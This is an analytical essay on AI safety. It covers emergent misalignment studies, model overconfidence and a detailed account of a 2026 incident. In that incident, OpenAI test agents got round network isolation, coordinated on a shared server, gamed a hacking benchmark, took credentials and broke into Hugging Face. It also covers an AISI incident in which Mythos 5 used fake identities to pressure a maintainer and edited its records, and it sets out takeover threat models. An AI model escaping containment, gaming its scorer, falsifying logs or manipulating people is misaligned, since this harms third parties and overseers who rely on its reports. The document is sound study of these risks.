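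So something more specific than general reliability probably changed between the two models. Every run on Zero Energy faced the same network, so a single obstacle that always stopped GPT-5.6 Sol and never stopped Astra would be enough to explain the difference. The length of the attack may also have mattered. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found in July that the older model did worse on tasks that required it to stay coherent for a long time. A model that overcame this weakness would improve much more on a long attack than on a short exercise.

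### What the developer expected

OpenAI's statements about Astra show how late a developer can learn what its model can do. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had tested Astra over the previous few days and had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than "High", the level below. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, which suggests that it was not fully ready for the result. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

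OpenAI had foreseen such a model to some extent. It published its framework for dangerous abilities in December 2023 so that it could plan for them before they arrived. Much like Lenin in Zurich, it expected the event but didn't know it was so near. A developer can also produce hacking ability without aiming for it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the AI Security Institute thinks that such abilities increasingly come as a by-product of better programming and greater independence. If a company knows this and still trains a model to program better, it has foreseen the hacking ability that results, even though it didn't intend it.

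The institute itself also underestimated how quickly models' hacking ability would grow. It measures the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported in May that newer models had already exceeded the institute's projections.

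### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers can also be surprised by how a model behaves. In 2025, Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. This means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000. Each example paired a request for help with Python code with an answer that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a quick way to make money and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

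Turner and colleagues, who reproduced the effect in much smaller models, report that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. OpenAI's researchers also called it surprising, because people would describe the training as "writing insecure code" and the result as something like "being evil", and it isn't obvious why the first should lead to the second.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect and found that training on bad advice about health, law, money, car maintenance and other subjects also caused it. Correct advice on the same subjects did not. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make quick money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Rewarding a different model for wrong answers had a similar effect, even though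 a reward gives much less information than a written example. The team traced the change largely to a pattern of internal activity that it calls a "toxic persona". On this account, the model had already learned about such a character from its original training text, and the bad advice made it more likely to answer as that character. Training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misbehaviour.

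Later studies give a wide range of rates:

- *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) trained models on bad medical, financial and sports advice. On 168 unrelated prompts, 27%, 35% and 27% of their answers were misaligned.
- In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised the rate for the model Llama-3.3-70B from zero to 41%.
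- Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models.
- Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on thirteen datasets. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible behaviour, the models' averages ran from 0.001 to 0.565.

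These rates are hard to compare because each study chose its own questions, training methods and rules for marking an answer as misaligned. The studies also disagree about model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the misalignment depends on apparently minor features of the data. In its experiments, the lengths of the answers largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure the misalignment almost at once.

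Researchers can now predict part of what surprised them in 2025. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how similar a model's internal representations of a prompt and of the training examples were before fine-tuning. In all twelve settings, fine-tuning had less effect on the model's answers to prompts that were less similar to the training examples. A developer could use this to guess which questions will produce bad answers. The method is less helpful when the developer has no reason to suspect the training data, as was the case in 2025.

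### What a model expects of itself

A model may fail to expect an outcome that it causes. Here, "expect" means only that the model gives the outcome a high probability when asked and makes choices that fit that probability. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested both the stated probabilities and the choices. Models from three families estimated their chances of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks, then tried to solve them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling them apart, except in the Claude family, which showed some improvement.

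In their second experiment, the researchers offered models a series of nine contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned a dollar if it solved the task and lost a dollar if it failed. The researchers had chosen the tasks so that the chance of success was 50%. Even after failing about half the time, all the models still overestimated how often they would succeed. Some Claude models learned to decline more of the contracts and made money, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made nothing. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, so the error was in the estimates. In the third experiment, the researchers asked models for a new estimate after each action in a longer task, and the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked.

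Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder programming tasks. A fresh agent built on the same model reviewed each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct:

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

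Asking a different company's model would not have helped much. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. Telling the reviewer to look for faults lowered its confidence by up to 15 points. In a newer test, *Blind Spots* (2026), the models overestimated their success by 13 to 41 points. None of these studies includes the Astra models, which may predict their own success more accurately.

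There is less evidence on whether models can predict their own behaviour than on whether they can predict their own success. Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that models could learn to predict their own answers better than another model could, but only on simple tasks. Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code would describe their code as insecure, although nobody had trained them to describe it. So a model may have some knowledge of its habits but still be poor at predicting what it can do.

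### From a wrong estimate to an unexpected reach

An overconfident agent usually achieves less than it expected, so overconfidence alone does not explain outcomes that are larger than expected. But it does lead the agent to attempt more. Under the terms of Barkan's contracts, an agent that believes its chance of success is 73% expects to gain 46 cents on average. If the true chance is 35%, it loses 30 cents on average. It therefore goes ahead when an agent with an accurate estimate would decline or ask for help. Outside a test, even a failed attempt can affect other people and programs. An agent that gives up halfway through repairing a shared database may already have changed records they rely on, and they will react to those changes even though the repair failed.

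An agent that underestimates itself can cause a surprise more directly. Much of what a new model has learned about AI comes from text about earlier, weaker models. It might therefore test a possible security flaw expecting nothing to happen, as a person might try the handle of a door they believe is locked. This is speculative, and Kaddour and colleagues' results suggest that underestimates are less common than overestimates. Their agents gave themselves less than a 30% chance of success in only 11% of the cases where they succeeded, but at least a 70% chance in 62% of the cases where they failed. These were ordinary programming tasks, though, and a model might be a worse judge of an ability that its predecessors lacked.

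Both groups of researchers asked only whether the agent would complete its task. An agent could predict this correctly and still not know what else its action would affect. Schabowski, for example, could have correctly predicted that he would manage to read a travel rule aloud without foreseeing that doing so would lead to the opening of the Berlin Wall.

### How far is this like a crowd?

A new ability can build up inside a model without showing in its behaviour until a small change brings it out, much like the hidden opposition in Kuran's account of revolutions. The altered attention heads are the best evidence, because they show that most of what the ability needed was already there. Misalignment can build up in a similar way. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona sometimes became active before their ordinary tests detected any misbehaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein found that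 misalignment usually appeared late in fine-tuning, after the model had nearly finished learning the task, so stopping earlier could often avoid it.

Developers can look inside the model and run the same test repeatedly, which gives them two advantages over anyone trying to foresee a revolution. The Shah's government, for example, could not rerun the events of 1978 to estimate how likely it was to fall.

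The comparison mostly fails for contagion. Each person who joins a riot gives others a reason to join, but a model that becomes better at hacking does not normally make other models better at it. The steps of a long task also don't influence one another the way rioters do. There are no other actors with thresholds, and no reproduction number to measure. Thousands of instances of a model get a new ability at once because they are copies. Contagion becomes possible when agents can use one another's discoveries, as some did in July 2026.

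## Did the AI agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident plan what they did?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions and turned a shared server into a message board, where they exchanged what they learned. This outcome depended on agents reacting to one another, unlike a jump in ability inside one model.

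Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' messages and the reasoning they wrote while they worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The other account, by OpenAI, also covers the two months before the attack.

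### From a stray file to a message board

The server supplied software packages to agents in training and testing. Many agents shared it, so each could leave things there for others to find. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents first wrote a file there on 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in training was given a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it required online documents that the agent could not open. The agent deliberately attacked the server to try to get online, but failed and accidentally left a file behind.

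Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach, so it left a note on the server asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. It seems to have expected little from this. Its reasoning, quoted in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), mentions the possibility of leaving a note and adds "but likely no". On 13 May, other agents began finding such notes and writing their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board, and a month later they gained administrator control of the server.

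People noticed several of these steps, but the information did not reach everyone who needed it:

| Date | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | The leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that the board existed or what it meant. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test, who were using the server as a message board. | Staff on call advised that the test need not stop. |
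| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents put the server out of action. Responders found signs of the administrator-level break-in. | OpenAI rebuilt the server, which wiped the board, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident. | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident had affected its own data. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to its agents, and then to Hugging Face credentials they had taken. | OpenAI stopped the tests, told Hugging Face, and made its part public on 21 July. |

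By the end of June, at least two groups of staff had seen the board. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had not been running such monitors on these tests.

### Four days on the new board

In ExploitGym, the July test, an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these are probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so each was nearly fifty times as likely to come up there as a task that had been solved before.

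On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, decided the task could not be done and left a message asking for ideas. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one wrote in its reasoning. Another considered asking the others about a problem they might already have solved.

Within about four hours, the agents had a way to work out the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scoring program would check how they got the flag and fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never used this check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Submitting an answer ended an agent's run, which made it hard for any agent to find this out and tell the others. Like the depositors at Toyokawa,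 the agents acted together on a false belief.

The agents set up several projects to make their cheating look legitimate. On 9 July an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a larger budget. It took over PHASEONE10841's notes and began organising hundreds of other agents. The same morning, PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had credentials for the site. An agent found some the next day and posted them. Early on 11 July that agent got Hugging Face's servers to disclose private data, and in the afternoon another agent, JAN183411, ran its own commands on the servers. The share of the board's active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%.

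Agents spent that night and the next day spreading through Hugging Face's systems and copying private data and code. At about 01:30 on the 12th, many of them stopped at the same moment, including JAN183411 and the other main coordinators. The investigators think an outside process ended these runs, but they don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on the 13th. By then about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Other agents continued to attack OpenAI's systems until 19 July and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

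### Why did they join?

The rush on 11 July looks like Granovetter's model of a riot, in which people join once enough others have. One agent admitted that the attack was outside the intended scope but went on because "task impossible, peers doing it". Another stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it took this as permission.

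Most agents had other reasons too. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents of their own classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring program or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
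| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent that sees a break-in succeed learns that the attack works, which is a reason to join even if only one other agent has tried it. In this respect the agents were more like Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, who reacted to the same news at the same time, than like rioters who wait until enough others have joined. About 95% of the agents were copies of a single research model, and many had similar tasks, so it isn't surprising that most of them responded alike. But they also got the news from one another, and each agent that repeated the break-in made the news more convincing. The records aren't enough to fully separate the effect of the agents' similarity from their influence on one another.

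The board's membership also grew differently from a simple epidemic. It gained 53 members in its first three hours but only 23 in the next three. Many of the later members were new agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July, so the final membership depended partly on how many agents the company launched. Only a few per cent of the agents it launched ever used the board.

### Would another agent have started it?

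The stray file of 8 May may have mattered very little. OpenAI does not report that the agent that left the note on 12 May had seen it. When the tests resumed after the July rebuild, agents were exchanging messages again within a day, and they started two boards. PHASEONE10841 set up its board without having found the messages that other agents were already leaving elsewhere on the server. Agents on the main board later invented personal mailboxes twice, apparently without copying the first version.

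Removing PHASEONE10841 would probably have changed little except the timing and the names, whereas replacing one person in Granovetter's square can stop a riot. Impossible tasks, long runs and a shared server made it likely that some agent would leave a message and that others would answer. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when it allowed them more reasoning. It also found, in a test it built afterwards, that running agents with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A forecaster would have learned more from these conditions than from PHASEONE10841's first message.

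PHASEONE10841 apparently misunderstood its own role. When others began to post, it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. The dry cleaner and his wife in Toyokawa made a similar mistake about the crowd outside the bank. But the agent was partly right, because others had discovered messaging without its help.

### When did a plan form?

Nobody has found an agent that set out on 8 July to attack Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, calls the attack an "offshoot" of the effort to cheat. The agent that took over PHASEONE10841's notes did more than any other to organise the cheating but did not lead the attack. It seems to have lost interest when its helpers found no link between Hugging Face's systems and its own task. JAN183411 led the attack with only a vague idea of what it might find. It reasoned that records on Hugging Face might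 contain something new even if every earlier attempt at its task had failed.

Yet the agents planned a great deal from 9 July on. They divided the work into "lanes", named owners for shared files, and posted HOLD or VETO when they wanted others to wait or stop. While it was active, the successor to PHASEONE10841 sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work from it, directly or through others. By 13 July some agents were signing messages cryptographically to prove who had written them.

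Some agents also recruited others for experiments that might ruin the volunteers' own tasks, which is hard to describe as merely following a crowd. The recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of budget, or that already expected to fail because they had seen their flag. One volunteer promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent reminded it that it had nothing to lose and that the result could save hundreds, and the volunteer appears to have given in.

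Their plans were short, however, and often went wrong. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, heard nothing, and went ahead. Another wrongly predicted when the agents' virtual computers would next restart, after seeing only a few restarts, and told a team to prepare. Agents overwrote one another's files and ignored requests to pause. Rivalry between agents can go further. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that agents in a shared workspace had shut down their rivals.

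The agents planned the later steps of the attack, but there is no sign that any of them planned the sequence that made it possible. The access they gained fits the definition of opportunistic influence, since they took it as chances arose, and two-thirds of the agents in the sample sought infrastructure or credentials for general use. Once JAN183411 was inside Hugging Face's systems, though, the spread through them was deliberate. Lenin's rise was also opportunistic for months before he planned an uprising, whereas the agents went from a request for ideas to an organised attack in less than three days.

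### They knew it was out of bounds

The investigators found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent wrote. Some refused to take part. One looked at what the others were doing, called it "clearly unethical", and left.

Agents could also restrain one another. One considered using a system that the agents had broken into to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access. It asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security, and the first agent complied. But in the roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none did so. One decided that reporting the credentials it had found wasn't its job.

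Some agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. They did this in about 7% of the transcripts, and as far as the investigators could tell, every case was a small test. The agents' stated aim was nearly always to fool the scoring program, and they seldom discussed hiding anything from people.

All this rules out an innocent accident, but not a cascade, which can include people who know what they are doing. Harald Jäger knew what would happen when he raised the barrier at the Berlin Wall, but he had not arranged for the crowd to be there. Similarly, an agent on 11 July could know that it was breaking into another company's servers without having foreseen this when it first asked for help.

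### What training had taught them

The research model behind most of the activity was in training while the first message board existed. OpenAI trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool found unofficial ways to communicate, and training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI later reviewed one training run and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

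Cheating developed in a similar way. An agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original gained access to the original, copied it, and received a reward. Attempts to probe systems outside the task also became more common during training. On 13 May, an agent had already used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file, although OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected with the July attack.

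When OpenAI rebuilt the server, it deleted the messages but not what the model had learned. The second board was therefore less of an accident than the first, and the speed of its growth is weak evidence of what agents without that training would do. The habit did not require a plan, because no agent had to intend that later versions of the model would inherit it. OpenAI did not intend to teach it either. The company wanted persistence and teamwork, and did not foresee what they would lead to when a task was impossible and the agents could access a shared server.

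### How far can the records be trusted?

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's premises and focused on events from 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training, so that part rests on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators were not paid, and they say they marked every important omission. They also acknowledge that wanting companies to invite outsiders in again influenced some of their drafting choices.

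The transcripts seem fairly complete. When the investigators picked 100 messages at random, they could trace 99 to agents in their collection, though small parts of many transcripts were missing. But there was far too much for people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Copies of the same model had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

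These records are still better evidence about planning than historians usually have. Nobody can read what Cosimo de' Medici was thinking, but the agents wrote down their reasoning and made little effort to disguise it, even while they were falsifying other records. A long-term plan shared by hundreds of agents would probably have left traces, though the records can't rule out a motive that never appeared in the written reasoning.

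### An agent that deceived people

Later in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident in which one model caused most of the harm. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

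In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

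This agent had a plan with several steps and did not need a group of agents to carry it out. It also manipulated a real person, something the agents on OpenAI's board had vetoed. A misconfigured prompt had led some agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge within its limits, much as impossible tasks had set off the search for help at OpenAI. AISI points out that the prompt is only part of the explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

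A cascade began here too, on a small scale. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. The runs ended too soon to show whether the cascade would have grown. AISI has since searched about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

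AISI then replayed the incident in simulations to find out what the model understood. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

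So a sincere belief that the targets were simulated probably does not explain all of the attacks. The reasoning may sometimes have been a justification instead, and the same could be true of the reasons OpenAI's agents gave. An agent that wrote "peers doing it" might have gone ahead even if no peers had. Wijk and colleagues could not test this by replaying the board without the other agents' messages, because they had no access to the model that drove the attack.

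## How could an AI system gain power without a plan to gain it?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 made many plans, but only after a series of chance discoveries had brought the company's servers within reach. In most accounts of an AI takeover, the plan comes first. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, counts an AI as seeking takeover only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to takeover. An AI that gained complete control by accident would not have sought takeover in this sense.

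### What a planned takeover requires

An AI goes "rogue", in Carlsmith's terms, when it seeks power in harmful ways that nobody intended. He lists the conditions for this in the typical case:

| Type of condition | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Agency | The AI can compare plans, choose one and carry it out. |
| | Planning actually drives what it does on this occasion. |
| | It sticks to the plan for long enough to finish it. |
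| | The plans it considers include one for going rogue. |
| Motivation | It cares at least a little about some result in the world. |
| | It looks far enough ahead to have time to win power and use it. |
| Incentive | Going rogue looks better to it, overall, than its best alternative. |

To explain the incentive condition, Carlsmith imagines an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and she would have to live abroad under a false name. Let p be her chance of success, A the value of the money to her, I her dislike of what she must do to get it, F the cost of failure, and N the value of carrying on with her job. She steals if p(A − I) − (1 − p)F is greater than N. With invented values of 10, 3, 8 and 2 for A, I, F and N, an even chance gives −0.5, which is less than N, so she keeps her job. Once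 p passes two-thirds, she steals, even though she is no greedier than before and dislikes stealing just as much.

Older arguments about AI takeover are often based on the assumption that a superintelligent system could take over easily and in many ways. For such a system, F hardly matters because failure is so unlikely, and I can be small because the system can choose a method it doesn't mind. Carlsmith expects AI development to produce the agency and motivation in his list, or something close to them, because companies want agents that can plan and finish long projects. He is less sure about the incentives, particularly for a system that might fail.

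These conditions all concern an AI's own decisions. But an AI's power also depends on how other agents, companies and governments respond, so an AI that doesn't meet the conditions can still gain power or help another AI gain it. For example, an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task probably doesn't have time to acquire extra computers and use them. But it does have time to switch off a security check that is in its way, and the check may stay off for years.

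Carlsmith doesn't claim that his list is complete. He has noted that a takeover might begin with AIs that want only a little more freedom or a few more resources, though he expects them to aim directly at takeover at some point. If he is right, an AI that began gaining power without a plan would eventually make one, but it might already have a great deal of power by then.

### Side effects and honest mistakes

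Anthropic's reports on the risks its models pose include harm that a model did not intend. Its *Risk Report* of February 2026 gave three reasons why a model might endanger an organisation that relied on it. The model might pursue dangerous goals persistently, pursue them only in some situations, or make "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations".

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, covers actions that go against the company's published principles for Claude or are plainly undesirable. It counts them "whether or not the increase in risk is intended by the model", so it includes side effects. The company had previously included mistakes, but this report excludes "honest mistakes".

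The April report also describes how a model could gain power as a side effect. When Mythos Preview met a technical obstacle, it occasionally got round it by ignoring its instructions. Anthropic thought it possible, though unlikely, that in an extreme case the model would leave a permanent security hole. The model might also set up an unmonitored copy of itself on the company's computers, just to avoid a limit on its permissions. Anthropic treats such a copy as a step towards catastrophe, whatever the model's reason for creating it.

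Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report keeps the exclusion. The report calls a computation misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's principles. Mowshowitz complains that the report concentrates on intentional harm, when most of the harm at OpenAI in July was incidental. His complaint seems too strong, since by his own summary Anthropic's definition of harm includes unintended harm.

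He is more convincing about mistakes, where he cites the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. An AI might carelessly start a group of helper agents or train a new model, and these might turn out misaligned. The careless AI would not be misaligned by Anthropic's definition, but it would have caused misalignment. The dry cleaner and his wife at Toyokawa also made an honest mistake, and so did Schabowski.

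A company can reasonably study misalignment separately from ordinary errors, but an estimate of the total probability of losing control has to include both, along with causes that nobody has thought of. *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary of the August report, criticizes Anthropic's case that its eight pathways to catastrophe cover nearly all the risk. On its reading, the company tried hard to think of pathways and these were the best it could come up with. That gives little assurance about cascades, which tend to surprise people who have thought hard about other risks.

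### A chain of failures

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) gives two of the best-known accounts of how people might lose control without a sudden takeover by one powerful system. The first begins with goals that are easy to measure. Machine learning can learn what lowers the number of reported crimes much more easily than what prevents crime, and what persuades people more easily than what helps them discover the truth. So society gets better at producing good figures. Investors still own their companies and try to do good with the profits, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. People correct the worst problems for a while, until the system becomes too complicated for them to understand. There may be no particular day when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

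In the other account, AI systems come to seek influence. Training tests a vast number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence has a reason to score well, so training may keep it, even though nobody intended to create it. If developers then give more responsibility to systems that seem helpful and straightforward, they also reward systems that only pretend to be. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. He finds it somewhat reassuring that training changes a model gradually, so the model might learn to do what people want before it is capable enough to pretend.

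Meanwhile, people come to depend on automated systems. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes a few of them fail. Each failure puts other systems in conditions they were not trained for, so more of them fail. At some point people can no longer recover, and the influence-seekers no longer have a reason to cooperate.

This account still involves some planning. An influence-seeker that behaves well until it no longer needs to could meet all of Carlsmith's conditions. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Christiano's essay, thought the account matched an older one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI prepares in secret and then turns on people. But no system in Christiano's version has to plan the war or the chain of failures, or even communicate with the others. The systems are more like Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, who each had their own reason to withdraw their money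 once others were withdrawing theirs.

The researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on the essay, objected that it misled readers about the role of force. A Vox article had said the essay described a world in which people become irrelevant and nobody needs robot armies. Shulman pointed out that if AI systems take over against people's wishes, they must end up controlling the means of coercion, which by then would be mostly automated. Christiano agreed that he had been unclear, and said that controlling the military was a central example of what he meant by influence. But he thought people would lose control before any robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to lose it. For example, military leaders might give an order and find that nothing obeys it.

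Shulman's objection matters for any unplanned route to power, because a government that still controls its police and army can switch off an AI system or take its property, even if the system runs much of the economy. Anyone describing such a route therefore has to explain how people lose that option. In Christiano's account, they give it up themselves by automating police forces, ministries and armies until their control depends on a complicated system that may not respond. This requires no seizure of power, but governments would have to automate the institutions they would need in an emergency.

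### Influence that no AI seeks

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence even if no AI system ever wanted any. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. Companies needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do most of this work more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to care what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be about as unresponsive to its citizens as some governments funded by oil.

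Each step has an ordinary motive. A company replaces staff with AI because its competitors have done so, and the pressure to follow grows as more competitors do, much as the pressure to join Granovetter's crowd grows with its size. Changes in one institution also reinforce changes in another. Companies that earn more from automation can spend more on lobbying, and the laws they obtain may allow more automation.

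This route needs the least planning of all, but it is odd to say that an AI "gains power" by it, because AI systems would make more of the decisions while the benefits might go to their owners for a long time. People could probably see it coming, since it would be slower than a bank run, and voters and legislatures would have years to object while they still had the power to do so. The danger is that people foresee the result and go ahead anyway, because any company or country that held back alone would fall behind. This fits Merton's "imperious immediacy of interest" better than it fits ignorance.

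### One instance with a goal

*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by Alex Mallen (Redwood Research, 2026), describes a quicker route, which starts inside a company that runs many copies of a model. Mallen calls an AI a *fitness-seeker* if it is motivated to do well in training and evaluation, for example by seeking reward. Such an AI should be safer than one with a secret long-term aim, because it is often easy to give it what it wants. Each instance also cares mainly about its own results, so it would inform on another instance for a reward. And because it wants to score well now, it tends to misbehave early, when developers can still notice.

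Mallen thinks that fitness-seekers could still cause people to lose control of AI, and the first way this could happen requires no ambition. If an AI tries to do well only where somebody can check its work, its safety research may look excellent but be poor. Developers who rely on that research could then build much more powerful systems with false confidence.

Some fitness-seekers might also change. Among millions of runs, one instance might start to pursue an ambitious, long-term goal, either by chance or because somebody gave it a very ambitious task. An instance that has hidden a small fault might need to hide more and more to avoid discovery. Or a reward-seeking model might realise that it receives no rewards after training, and have to work out what to pursue instead. Mallen thinks the result of such reflection is very hard to predict.

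The instance could then pass its goal on through memory files, chat channels or shared code. An instance with a long-term goal has a reason to recruit others, because they can help achieve it, whereas an instance whose goal is a high score on its current task has little reason to recruit or to defend its outlook. Long-term goals could therefore spread even if they rarely arise.

Mallen gives xAI's chatbot Grok as an example of a trait spreading. For a time, Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X. This shows that a strange habit can spread, but a habit is easier to copy than a goal that takes weeks of work. Mallen calls the whole analysis speculative, and ranks this route as the most plausible direct path from a company's internal use of AI to catastrophic loss of control, though only "among implausible options".

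An ambitious instance could recruit other instances that don't share its goal by promising them rewards after a takeover. It could easily keep the promise because they want so little. They would have reason to believe the promise only if a takeover looked likely, but each recruit would make a takeover look more likely and the next instance easier to recruit. Revolutions gather speed the same way in Kuran's account.

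### A million runs a day

Much depends on whether a goal spreads. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company runs a model a million times a day, and each run has a one in ten million chance of acquiring an ambitious goal. On average, one run would acquire such a goal every ten days, or about 37 a year. If the company had tested the model 100,000 times before release, it would have had about a 1% chance of seeing even one case.

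Let R, the reproduction number, be the average number of other instances that directly adopt the goal from one that has it. If the number of adopters follows a Poisson distribution, three invented values of R give these results:

| R | Average length of a chain | Chains that reach 100 instances | Such chains in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 instances | Practically none | Practically none |
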